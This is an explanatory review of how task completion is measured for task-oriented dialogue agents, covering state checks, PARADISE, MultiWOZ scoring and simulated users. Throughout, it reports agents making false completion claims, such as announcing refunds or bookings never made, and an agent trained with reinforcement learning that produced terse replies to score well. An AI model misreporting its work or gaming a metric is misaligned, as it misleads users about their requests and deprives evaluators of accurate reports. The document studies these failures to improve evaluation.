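# Task completion rate for dialogue agents and the failure of declaring a task finished too early

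## What it means for a dialogue agent to finish a task

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a conversational system that helps its user reach a concrete goal, such as booking a flight or returning a pair of shoes. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter, traces the idea to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. Such systems work from a form with empty fields (origin, destination, date). The simplest ask questions until every field is filled, then query a database and report the result. Many newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text. They act by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. These agents are far more flexible, but they can also write a fluent sentence about a refund without ever calling the function that issues one.

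The usual measure of what a dialogue agent gets done is the task completion rate, which is the share of conversations that reach the user's goal by whatever test of completion the evaluator has chosen. Two evaluators who choose different tests can honestly report quite different rates for the same conversations. A respectable rate can also hide premature completion, in which the agent claims to be done, or closes the task, before it has reached the goal or before the user can accept the result.

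### A refund and a change of address

Suppose a customer has ordered a $40 desk lamp and a rug. The lamp arrived with a cracked base, and the rug is still in the warehouse. She has moved since ordering, and she asks the shop's chat agent to refund the lamp and send the rug to her new address. The agent looks up the order and reads back the new address, which she confirms. It then writes, "You're all set! Your refund is on its way and the rug will go to your new address," and the chat window closes.

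Did the agent finish the task? That depends on three separate facts, and the closing message settles only one of them.

A state check is a program that compares the records left at the end of a conversation with the records that the task required. In the shop's case, there should be a $40 refund for the lamp and a new delivery address for the rug, and nothing else should have changed. The program can confirm this without reading the chat. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values this kind of check because it removes subjective judgement from the assessment. The check is usually strict, so if the refund went through but the address stayed the same, the whole task fails.

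A completion claim is any statement or signal by the agent that the task is done. Saying "You're all set" is one, and so is changing a support ticket to "solved" without telling the customer.

Finally, the customer may or may not have accepted the result. An acknowledgement is a user's sign, given after the agent has reported the result, that she accepts it. Her earlier "yes" to the address doesn't qualify, because at that point she was agreeing to a plan. Jurafsky and Martin describe that sort of question ("Is that correct?") as a way for a system to check that it has understood a request, which is useful but comes before the work. In this conversation the window closed on the report, so she never had the chance to object. (Recognising an acknowledgement in real speech or text is harder than it sounds.)

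The three facts vary more or less independently, and the combinations deserve different names.

| Records changed as required? | Agent claimed it? | User accepted? | In the refund conversation | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both changes exist, the agent reports them, she writes "great, thanks" | Completed and acknowledged |
| Yes | Yes | No | Both changes exist, but the chat closes on the report | Unacknowledged closure |
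| Yes | No | No | Both changes exist, but the agent falls silent or keeps asking for the order number | Missing termination |
| No | Yes | Yes | No refund exists, the agent reports one, she thanks it | False success |
| No | Yes | No | No refund exists, the agent reports one and closes the chat | False success and unacknowledged closure |
| No | No | No | The agent tells her that it can't issue the refund and brings in a colleague | Honest failure |
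| No | No | No | The agent changes the address, never gets to the refund, and stops | Premature termination |

The table has no row for a user who accepts a result that the agent never reported, because an acknowledgement by definition follows a report. She might see the refund in her banking app and be happy with it, but nothing in the conversation would show that.

False success is a completion claim that the state check contradicts. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer $686 was refunded to their card when the database has no record of a refund. Advani found false success to be common in some settings, and it is easy to miss because the customer leaves believing the problem is solved. A partly true claim also counts, such as "you're all set" when the address was changed but the refund wasn't issued.

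An honest failure is a failed task in which the agent says that it could not finish or hands the user to a person. It lowers the completion rate as much as declaring the task finished too early, but it is much better for the customer, because she knows that she still has a lamp to return.

The three forms of premature completion are false success, premature termination and unacknowledged closure. Premature termination means stopping with required steps undone, with or without a completion claim. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a similar definition, in which the agent stops before it has satisfied the required end conditions. An agent that skips the refund and announces success commits both premature termination and false success. An agent that refunds the lamp and changes the address, but wrongly refunds the rug too, commits only false success, because it has left no step undone but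 its "all set" fails the state check. Unacknowledged closure means ending a task, or counting it as done, when the user has not accepted the result, whether or not the agent reached the goal.

The opposite mistake is missing termination, a term from *DIG to Heal* (2026), a study of cooperating software agents. It applies when all the work is done but no completion signal follows within a reasonable time. *Diagnosing with Insights* describes a related error, the "termination miss", in which an assistant carries on working after producing its final answer. A customer who hears nothing is likely to ask again, and a careless agent might then refund the lamp twice. A completion rate based on state checks counts the silent agent as a success, while one based on completion claims counts it as a failure.

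### The rate as a fraction

Written out, the measure is simple:

task completion rate = conversations that reached the user's goal ÷ conversations counted

Jurafsky and Martin give the plainest definition of task completion rate, the percentage of times the system booked the right flight or put the right event on the calendar. The difficulty is deciding what to count in the numerator and the denominator.

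A state check compares the database at the end of a conversation with a result specified in advance, so it works when completing the task should leave a known record there. It ignores how the agent reached that result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn, et al., 2024), a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, acknowledges that passing its check may be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still leave the right records.

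Where no such records exist, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether the agent completed the task. An LLM judge is cheap to run and can assess almost any conversation. But the words of the conversation are often its only evidence, and Advani found that confident closing words mislead it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends pilot experiments to test a judge's accuracy and consistency before relying on it.

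Tests also need a customer, and hiring people to play one is expensive, so a language model called a simulated user takes the role. It receives a private brief (who you are, what you want, what you will settle for), writes the customer's side of the chat, and in τ-bench sends a stop signal that ends the conversation. Jain, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval-ToD*, built a simulated user that plays the owner of a faulty gadget. When it also knew the correct fix, it gave the answer away by asking the agent whether to try the Bluetooth settings next, so they moved the solution to a separate model that only checks the agent's proposals. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that simulated users may also rate the agent after the conversation.

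A simulated user can repeat the same request as often as the tester likes, so the tester can measure reliability with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent attempts. If an agent handles the lamp and the rug correctly nine times in ten, its pass^8 on that task is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent.

The completion rate depends on which conversations are counted and which outcomes count as completed tasks. Suppose the shop's agent has 100 conversations in a day. In 60 of them, the customer gets everything she asked for. Another 15 customers leave midway, 10 go to a human colleague, and 10 ask for refunds that the shop's policy forbids, which the agent correctly refuses. The agent botches the last 5. The completion rate is 60 percent if every conversation counts, about 71 percent (60 out of 85) without the customers who left, and 80 percent (60 out of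 75) without the transfers as well. If the correct refusals also count as completed tasks, which is defensible because the agent did what it should have done, the rate rises to about 93 percent (70 out of 75).

*ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) excludes abandoned goals from the completion rate on the grounds that a cancellation is not a system failure. That seems right when a customer changes her mind, but not when she gives up because the agent has asked for her order number three times. The paper also excludes goals that are waiting on something else. In its worked example, one goal succeeds, one fails, and a third cannot start because of the failure. The rate is 1/2, whereas counting all three goals would give 1/3. This avoids penalizing the agent twice for one mistake, which is fair, but it also means that an agent that fails early, at the step on which everything else depends,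 has few failures counted against it.

Zhang and colleagues count goals rather than conversations. If the agent changes the address but doesn't issue the refund, it has completed one of two goals but not the whole conversation. The choice of unit also affects commercial dashboards. Microsoft counts a return and an exchange in a single chat as two sessions, and its *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* warns that two Microsoft products can show different resolution rates for the same conversation.

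Escalating a conversation to a person only sometimes means the agent failed. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* separates escalations that a business rule requires (a customer wants to transfer more than $25,000), escalations after the agent has failed three times, and escalations the customer requests. Only escalation after repeated failure looks clearly like the agent's fault. A low escalation rate doesn't prove success either. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, observes that users who leave early with their problem unsolved are never counted as escalations.

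When policy forbids a refund, the correct final records are the same as the starting ones, so an agent that does nothing will match them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while a GPT-4o agent passed about 35 percent. Benchmark builders can design around this problem, and *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 0 of its 397 tasks. But a pass still doesn't show whether a customer got her refund or was correctly refused. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the people in their study a separate survey answer for cases where policy ruled out the task and the agent explained this properly.

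Whether a task counts as finished can depend on when it is checked. Braggaar and colleagues include an invented chat about returning a pair of shoes, in which a human employee who has taken over from a chatbot promises a return label and says the refund will follow in three working days. The customer replies "Yes thank you". She has accepted the result, but the refund has not been paid. The task is about done if she only wanted a label, but if she wanted the refund, nobody can know whether it is done until later in the week.

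Customer-service software still has to decide when a task is finished. Zendesk, which sells such software, waits at least 72 hours after the customer's last activity before counting an interaction as resolved. Microsoft is quicker. Under one of its rules, a session counts as "resolved implied" if the agent has reached its end-of-conversation step and the customer lets the session time out. Our lamp buyer, whose window has closed, might well fall into that category, and the completion rate would then include the closure as a success even though the buyer never acknowledged it.

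### Correct answers and finished tasks

Answer correctness measures whether a reply is true or matches a reference answer, regardless of what the agent did or failed to do. It therefore differs from task completion, which depends on what happened. Braggaar and colleagues found that correctness tends to concern the system's utterances. They also found that it was one of the two qualities researchers measured most often, appearing at least 20 times in their sample, while success appeared fewer than 15 times.

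Suppose an agent tells the lamp buyer, "Items that arrive damaged qualify for a full refund within 30 days, and the money goes back to the card you paid with." This is accurate, but the agent then does nothing. Another agent records the refund and the new address, then writes, "ok lamp money back done 40, rug it go new house now." The customer would be better off with the second agent, but a grader that judges only the replies would prefer the first, especially if it measures overlap with a model answer.

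Averaging over the correct parts of a task doesn't show whether the agent finished it. Jurafsky and Martin describe a system that hears a request for a meeting with Chris at 10:30 in a particular room and records the person and the room correctly but the time as 11:30. Their slot error rate, the share of fields with wrong values, is only one in three, even though the meeting is in the calendar at the wrong time.

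Developers of dialogue agents mostly measure task completion separately from other qualities of a conversation. Jain and colleagues report factual correctness apart from goal completion. Microsoft's software grades a sample of answers on criteria such as relevance and completeness, and tracks session outcomes in a different chart. Zendesk's *Understanding the AI agents dashboard in analyst copilot EAP* lists a rate for conversations in which the agent correctly interpreted the request and followed the right workflow, whether the result was a resolution or a transfer. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores user sentiment alongside task success and cautions that positive sentiment does not guarantee task success.

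The two measures agree when the customer's goal is information, because a correct answer then completes the task. If the customer had only wanted to know whether a cracked lamp qualifies for a refund, the reply about policy would have been enough. Many real requests involve both information and action, and τ-bench allows for this by requiring certain facts, such as the refund amount, in the agent's messages as well as the right changes in the database. An evaluator therefore has to know what the customer wanted before deciding whether a correct answer was enough.

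## PARADISE, a 1997 method for scoring telephone agents

In the early 1990s, researchers often scored a telephone agent by writing a key of acceptable answers and reporting the percentage of its replies that matched. But an agent can respond sensibly to a caller in more than one way. If a caller asks about evening trains, one agent might list them all, while another asks which city the caller is leaving from. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, point out that a key with a single correct reply to each question can't be used to compare the two agents. At MIT, Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues (1992) had already begun experimenting with measures of whether people completed their tasks.

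### Two train-timetable agents

One such measure was transaction success. Danieli and Gerbino (1995), in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, defined it as the system's success in giving callers the information they needed, if its database held it. They used the measure to compare two versions of a telephone agent for Italian train times, built partly at their laboratory in Turin.

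Speech recognition was poor (word accuracy in the first trial was 52 percent), so the system could easily mistake "Torino" for "Trento". The explicit version asked the caller a yes-or-no question to confirm what it had recognized before moving on. The implicit version included what it had recognized in its next question, such as what time the caller wanted to leave Trento, and relied on the caller to correct any mistake.

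Twenty people who had never used a computerised telephone service took part in the first trial, and fifteen laboratory staff took part in the second. Everyone called both versions. Pictures showed them which cities to travel between, so the researchers knew what each call should produce.

| Callers and version | Transaction success | Average turns | Average call |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time callers, explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
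| First-time callers, implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| Staff, explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| Staff, implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

With first-time callers, the explicit version succeeded in about 27 more calls per hundred, but each call took almost two minutes longer. Dividing the average call time by the success rate gives nearly equal times per successful call, about 6 minutes 46 seconds for the explicit version and 6 minutes 32 seconds for the implicit one. For staff, the implicit version looks much better, at 3 minutes 35 seconds against 5 minutes 20. But this calculation counts only the minutes spent on a failed call, and a caller who turns up for a train that leaves from another city loses more time than that.

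The versions also differed in ways other than confirmation. The explicit version offered details such as ticket prices, which lengthened its calls, and it kept going when speech recognition went badly. The implicit version gave up after three requests to repeat and advised the caller to contact a human operator, so in some of its failed calls it presumably admitted that it couldn't complete the task.

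Danieli and Gerbino could report both success and call length, but they had no way to tell which mattered more to the agent's overall performance.

### What the task requires

In *PARADISE* (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation, 1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two. Their running example uses the Turin agents, called Agent A (explicit confirmation) and Agent B (implicit confirmation), with invented data.

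The evaluator first records what the task requires, separately from how an agent carries it out, in an attribute-value matrix. This matrix lists the pieces of information that caller and agent must exchange and the values each can take. The simplified train task has four attributes: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. The agent must learn the first three from the caller and then tell the caller the departure time. For each test scenario, the evaluator fills in a key, such as Turin, Milan, evening, 8 pm, and compares it with the values the call produced. In the sample conversations, Agent A needs 23 utterances and Agent B needs 10, but both arrive at the same four values, so they are equally successful.

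The results of many calls go into a confusion matrix, a grid with a column for each value in the keys and a row for each value recorded in the calls. If a caller was supposed to leave from Turin and the agent got that right, the evaluator adds one to the cell where the Turin column meets the Turin row. If the agent heard Trento and nobody corrected it, the evaluator adds one to the Trento row of the same column. Correct values therefore fall on the diagonal. Misunderstandings that the caller and agent resolve before the call ends don't count as errors in the matrix, but they count later as costs.

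In the invented test, each agent handles 100 calls with four values per call, so each grid holds 400 entries. Agent A has 318 on the diagonal and Agent B has 236, so the observed agreement, P(A), is 318/400 = 0.795 for Agent A and 236/400 = 0.59 for Agent B.

An agent would get some values right by luck, and more of them if there are only a few to choose from. Walker and colleagues correct for this with the kappa coefficient, a statistic that researchers already used to measure agreement between people sorting items into categories:

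κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. To estimate it, the evaluator divides each column's total by 400, squares the result, and adds the squares for all fourteen columns. This gives 0.079 for both agents because their callers had the same scenarios.

Agent A: κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

Agent B: κ = (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Kappa is 1 when every value is right and 0 when the agent does no better than chance. Correcting for chance is meant to make different tasks comparable. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998) tested two real agents. ELVIS, which read people their email over the phone, got a larger share of values right than TOOT, which gave American train times. But TOOT's values were harder to guess, so the two had similar kappas.

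The size of the correction depends on which values the evaluator puts in the same grid. With all fourteen values in one grid, the formula treats confusing "Milan" with "morning" as a possible error, which makes agreement by chance look rare. In a grid for departure city alone, Agent A gets 78 of 100 values right, almost the same share as before, but P(E) rises to 0.265 and kappa falls to 0.70.

Kappa is also calculated from individual values rather than whole calls, so it isn't a task completion rate. Agent A's 82 wrong values could be spread over as few as 23 calls or as many as 82, so between 18 and 77 of its hundred callers got everything right. Walker and colleagues regard credit for partial success as an advantage, and it helps identify where an agent goes wrong.

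The matrix records only the information exchanged, which is a more serious limitation, at least for agents that are supposed to do things. To cover bookings, Walker and colleagues add a fifth attribute, the type of request, which can be "reserve" or "purchase". In their example, the agent mentions an 8 am train to Rome, the caller asks it to reserve a seat, and the conversation stops there. The fifth attribute now has the value "reserve", which is all the key requires, even though nobody has reserved a seat. An agent that hung up at this point (premature termination) could get a perfect kappa, and so could one that announced a booking it had never made (false success).

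A second example, about repairing an electrical circuit, comes closer to checking the outcome. Its matrix has an attribute for whether the repair passed a test. The agent asks the caller what the display shows after the repair before declaring that the circuit works, though it still relies on the caller's report.

### Setting the weights

PARADISE combines success and cost in a performance function:

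Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances in the call or the number that repair misunderstandings. The weights α and wᵢ determine how much each factor matters. N puts the factors on a common scale by subtracting each one's average across calls and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances scores −0.83.

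To set the weights, the evaluator surveys callers after each call about how satisfied they were, then runs a multiple linear regression to find the weights that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the survey scores. The weights show how much success matters relative to brevity, a comparison Danieli and Gerbino lacked. The formula can then predict satisfaction for new calls without a survey.

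Walker and colleagues try this on sixteen invented callers, eight for each agent. The number of utterances drops out of the regression, partly because it rises and falls almost in step with the number of repairs. What remains is:

Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repair utterances)

Agent A has the higher average kappa, 0.83 against 0.66, which adds about 0.10 to its score. But its calls average 27 repair utterances, against about 10 for Agent B, which subtracts about 0.54. Agent A scores −0.44 and Agent B +0.44, although the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

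The agent that fails more often therefore scores higher. The arithmetic is correct, but "performance" here means predicted satisfaction, and these callers disliked repairs more than they valued getting the right train. The callers are fictional, so the result shouldn't be taken as a judgment on explicit confirmation. In the real first trial, Danieli and Gerbino found that corrections took up 10 percent of turns with the explicit version and 27 percent with the implicit one, so the invented data may assign the heavier burden of repairs to the wrong version.

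The weights fitted to real data have not been very stable. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a formula fitted to ELVIS predicted satisfaction considerably better for TOOT than for ANNIE, a voice-dialling system. In an early test of a voice email agent, *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997), kappa had no significant effect on satisfaction. Callers completed the task in 33 of 36 cases, so success varied too little for a regression to show whether it mattered to them. Even so, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes PARADISE as still a widely used baseline.

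### Callers who wrongly believed they had succeeded

For *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent* (1998), Litman, Pan and Walker asked twelve people to do four tasks each with TOOT. A typical task was to find a train from New York to Philadelphia at the weekend, as close as possible to 4 pm, and write down its departure and travel times. The researchers compared each call with a key, as PARADISE prescribes, and also asked the callers whether they had completed the task.

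Of the 48 calls, callers believed that 39 had succeeded, but only 27 had. Every caller who had succeeded knew it, so the remaining calls divide into 12 in which the caller was wrongly satisfied that the task was done and 9 in which the caller knew that it wasn't. The completion rate is 56 percent by the key and 81 percent by the callers' own account. (Zhou and colleagues set people's judgements against state checks again in 2026.)

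Seven trains matched the Philadelphia request, and the right one left at 4:00. One version of TOOT read out the first three trains, which included the right one. The other version, designed to be more cooperative, read out only the earliest and the latest, at 3:00 and 5:00, and then invited the caller to ask for the full list, narrow the search, or say "continue" if the answer was sufficient. A caller could easily have said "continue" and ended up with a train that matched the request but was the wrong answer. Average kappa on this task was 100 percent for the first version and 65 percent for the second.

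Interruptions may also have contributed. TOOT's prompts repeated what it had recognized so that callers could catch mistakes, but callers could talk over the prompts. Litman and colleagues found that callers who interrupted to save time often skipped the confirmation.

In the regression, callers' belief that they had completed the task significantly predicted satisfaction, as did recognition accuracy and the number of interruptions, but kappa did not. Walker and colleagues found the same difference between belief and kappa with ELVIS. This makes sense because callers answered the survey soon after hanging up and could only judge by what they knew. A caller who had written down the wrong train might not yet know about the mistake.

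This matters most if developers use the score to improve the agent. Walker and colleagues suggest treating the performance score as a reward from which an agent can learn which strategies work best. But if the formula uses the caller's belief in place of kappa, a call that leaves the caller wrongly believing the task is done earns as much credit for completion as a real success, and more than a failure the agent admits. Training would then reward the agent for sounding finished whether or not it was.

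Kappa doesn't fully solve this problem. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that PARADISE doesn't distinguish between giving a wrong solution and giving none, and that they hadn't looked at how each affects user satisfaction.

There is some evidence that callers mark agents down for giving honest bad news. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, tested a weather-information system in two experiments, with a hidden person replacing the speech recognizer so that recognition errors wouldn't hide other effects. In the first experiment, the strongest predictor of low satisfaction was how often the system said that the requested information wasn't available. In the second, a new dialogue manager steered people towards information that the system did have, and the effect disappeared.

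Callers' belief that they completed the task doesn't always predict satisfaction better than the objective measure does. When Hajdinjak and Mihelič modelled satisfaction with the dialogue manager, the formula included perceived completion in the first experiment and kappa in the second. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, a later study of TOOT, found that the main predictors were recognition accuracy, task success and elapsed time, all measured objectively. It is difficult to say when one measure will predict better than the other, because the samples were small and most callers succeeded in some of the experiments.

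All of these comparisons were possible because the researchers had set the tasks and knew the right answers. When people call with their own tasks, the right answers aren't known in advance, and Walker and colleagues note that somebody has to judge subjectively whether the caller accomplished the task. The caller is the obvious person to ask, but in the TOOT experiment callers would have been wrong about one call in four.

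## MultiWOZ, where success was read off the text of the replies

PARADISE required people to make the calls, and recruiting callers for every new version of an agent is slow and expensive. Researchers who trained agents on written conversations could more cheaply take an existing conversation between two people, have the agent write one side again, and score what it wrote. They often used MultiWOZ, the Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz dataset, for this.

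For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge. They used a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a person plays the part of the machine, here the clerk. Crowd workers, 1,249 in all, played both roles. The tourist received a written task in instalments. One task was to book a four-star hotel in the centre for three people for five nights, then a table for the same group at 18:30 at a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there wasn't any. The tourist also had to get a reference number for each booking. The clerk searched a database by entering the tourist's requirements in a web form, which also recorded what the tourist wanted at each point.

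The conversations cover hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis, all of which can involve a booking, as well as attractions, a hospital and the police. About two thirds of the conversations involve more than one of these subjects. Budzianowski and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for testing, all of them fully successful.

### Inform and Success

In a test, the agent reads the conversation up to one of the tourist's messages and writes a reply. The test program then moves on to the tourist's next recorded message, whatever the agent wrote. At the end it calculates two rates:

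- The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the agent offered something (a particular hotel, restaurant or train) that meets the tourist's requirements.
- The Success rate is the share in which the agent also supplied everything the tourist asked to know about it, such as a phone number, a postcode or a booking reference.

The program scores replies in "delexicalised" form, with placeholders such as [NAME] and [PHONE] in place of the actual details. Suppose a tourist wants the phone number and postcode of an expensive French restaurant. The agent replies, "[NAME] serves French food and is expensive. Shall I book a table?" The tourist says no and asks for the details, and the agent answers, "The phone number is [PHONE] and the postcode is [POSTCODE]."

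For Inform, the program finds [NAME] and searches the database using the requirements the agent had noted by then. If the agent had noted "French" and "expensive", the search returns suitable restaurants and the conversation passes. If it had missed the price, the search might return a cheap restaurant and the conversation could fail. For Success, the program also looks for [PHONE] and [POSTCODE] in the replies. Both are there, so the conversation passes again. If the agent had left out the postcode, the conversation would have passed Inform and failed Success.

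The program never checks a phone number. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that placeholders hide serious errors such as a wrong hotel name.

Suppose the agent had added "I have booked [NAME]" to its last reply. The conversation would still pass both measures, even though nobody asked for a table and none was booked. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) apply the scoring rules to a similar case. The agent announces a booking it hasn't made, the tourist declines, and the conversation counts as a success.

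The first agent that Budzianowski and colleagues tested scored 71.3 percent on Inform and 61.0 percent on Success, even though they gave it the tourist's requirements from the clerk's form. They warned that evaluating an agent without real users can be misleading.

### A tourist who could not react

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call the main problem "policy mismatch". In one of their examples, the human clerk asked a tourist what price range she preferred, and she answered, "Expensive would be great." If an agent under test asks the equally reasonable question of which part of town she would like to eat in, it still gets her recorded answer about price.

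Such mismatches seem to have been common. BLEU measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the human clerk's. An agent called MTTOD averaged 19.5, but 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. Many of those replies may have been sensible, even though the clerk replied differently.

The recording also makes it nearly impossible to detect premature completion. It fixes how long the conversation lasts, so an agent can't end it early. If the tourist thanked the human clerk, the agent receives the same thanks, even if it has invented a booking. Nekvinda and Dušek also note that the database doesn't record whether a table or room is free, so a booking can't fail.

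Success can even depend on whether the agent says it completed the task. In an example from Acikgoz and colleagues, a user asks for a table, and the conversation scores zero if the agent doesn't confirm the reservation. An agent that couldn't book the table could therefore pass by making up a confirmation, but would fail if it admitted the problem.

The Success rate is therefore closer to answer correctness than to task completion. It depends on what the replies mention, and the placeholders make it a loose test even of that. This does little harm when the tourist only wants a phone number, but it is a serious problem for the hotel and the table at 18:30, which the tourist needs booked.

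### One name, several scores

Researchers also calculated the rates in different ways. Nekvinda and Dušek found that research groups used five styles of placeholder and differed in how they prepared the data and reported results. When they rescored 13 agents under conditions as similar as they could manage, DAMD's success rate fell from a reported 60.4 percent to 47.6, and UBAR's from 81.8 to 70.3. A new agent that scored 65 percent with its own script might have seemed to rank between the two, even though its score wasn't comparable to either of theirs. Braggaar and colleagues also found that studies across the field measured the same quality in many different ways.

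Nekvinda and Dušek also scored the human clerks' own replies, which got 93.7 percent on Inform and 90.9 percent on Success. If the clerks really did complete the task in every test conversation, the Success measure wrongly fails about one conversation in eleven. It can also pass a conversation in which the booking doesn't exist.

### Letting the user answer back

Cheng and colleagues replaced the recorded tourist with a simulated user built on T5, a small language model. The simulated user receives the tourist's task, crosses off each part as the conversation deals with it, and stops when nothing is left, when either side says goodbye or thank you, or when the conversation gets too long. They tested their own versions of three agents with both the recorded tourist and the simulated user.

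| Agent | Success, recorded tourist | Success, simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| MTTOD after reinforcement learning | not tested | 97.1% |

All three agents did better when the user could respond to them, so testing on recorded conversations had probably lowered their scores. The ranking also changed, with MTTOD first on recorded conversations and UBAR first in live ones.

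The last row comes from training MTTOD and the simulated user together, with a reward whenever a conversation met the tourist's goal. Some of the agent's replies became very terse, such as "Cote is cb21uf", which gives a restaurant's name and postcode. Cheng and colleagues explain that names and postcodes matter for calculating the two rates, so the agent had learned to produce them at the expense of readable English. The simulated user was also learning, and some of the improvement may have come from it becoming easier to serve.

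Cheng and colleagues suggest that MultiWOZ might be close to solved, but they kept the old definitions of Inform and Success. Their simulated user fixed the mismatch, but the evaluation still didn't check whether any booking existed. The score of 97.1 percent is also higher than the human clerks got on the recorded conversations, even though the clerks had completed their tasks.

Some later work uses an LLM judge instead of searching for placeholders. In *MAC* (2025), the judge decides whether the agent's final response meets every requirement in the task, including booking details such as the number of people. This better tests whether the agent understood the request, but the judge still relies on what the agent wrote.

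### Scoring each goal and each turn

Inform and Success each give one verdict for a whole conversation, which can be misleading when the user wants several things and gets only some of them. *Joint Goal Segmentation and Goal Success Prediction on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes an exchange with a commercial voice assistant in which the user gets the music she asked for, then tries to turn on a lamp and gives up when the assistant asks which one she means.

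PARADISE avoided this difficulty because the researchers knew where each task began and ended. Wang and colleagues at Amazon Alexa AI trained a model to find where goals begin and end. For each turn, it predicts whether the user is starting a new goal or continuing the previous one, and whether the goal was a success, a failure or "unactionable". They trained it on about 500,000 hand-labelled conversations, in which 75 percent of goals were successes, 14 percent unactionable and 11 percent failures.

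Wang and colleagues compared the model with a single human annotator, using the majority vote of three annotators as the correct answer. The model was 3.5 percentage points less accurate at finding the boundaries, but 2.4 points more accurate at getting both the boundaries and the outcome right. It was also slightly worse than the annotator at recognising failures, which Wang and colleagues attribute to having too few examples. Those cases would matter most to anyone looking for tasks that an agent closed too early.

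*Mind the Goal* (2025) also divides conversations into goals, calculates a goal success rate, and adds a cause for each failure. It starts a new goal whenever the user expresses a new information need. That works well for questions, but a user who asks about a refund and then requests it may have expressed one need or two, and the success rate depends on how many are counted.

In TD-Eval, an LLM judge rates every reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fits the conversation, agrees with the database results and follows the rules for the task, such as collecting the necessary details before making a booking. A second stage ranks the agents by comparing their whole conversations in pairs.

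In an example from Acikgoz and colleagues, a search returns no restaurants, but the agent tells the user that it has found one. The agent corrects itself later, and the conversation scores 100 percent on both Inform and Success. The turn-level judge has access to the empty search result and marks the false reply down.

To test whether people agree with these scores, Acikgoz and colleagues asked nine annotators to rate 90 conversations, 54 of them based on MultiWOZ tasks. They measured agreement using Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. On the MultiWOZ conversations, agreement with the human ratings was 0.40 for the traditional Success rate, 0.47 for a version without placeholders, and 0.63 for TD-Eval.

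This is an improvement, but the evidence is fairly limited. The annotators came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and in a preliminary round nearly 90 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5. With so few bad conversations, it is hard to know how well the judge would do on an agent that often fails. The ratings also concern the quality of replies, so a good average could include a reply that falsely says a booking went through.

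### MultiWOZ tasks with a working database

Researchers still use MultiWOZ tasks in 2026, but some now check what the agent did. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, had to build new software for this because the original dataset has no complete system in which an agent can make a booking. In their version, the agent calls tools that change a database, and success is judged by checking the database's state, as in τ-bench, so an agent that writes "I have booked" without booking anything fails.

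Shim and colleagues kept 89 tasks that require bookings and dropped those in which the user only wants information, because answering a question doesn't change the database. The old Success rate made most sense for the dropped tasks. The new test can verify bookings, which the old one couldn't, but it no longer checks whether the agent can give users correct information, such as a phone number.

To keep the simulated user from leaving too soon, these tests also use a separate language model to check whether the agent still has something to do, or is waiting for the user's confirmation, before the conversation can end. With cooperative users, GPT-4.1-mini completed 92.7 percent of the tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano completed 23.6 percent. When users kept going off topic, GPT-4.1-nano fell to 9.8 percent. Across the agents tested, such users made it more common for an agent to book nothing.

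*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) ran 50 MultiWOZ tasks with a final-state check and repeated each one to measure reliability. With an ordinary simulated user, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a pass^4 of 0.916, compared with 0.320 on τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-5.4-nano succeeded in 80 percent of single attempts at the MultiWOZ tasks, but its pass^4 was 0.532.

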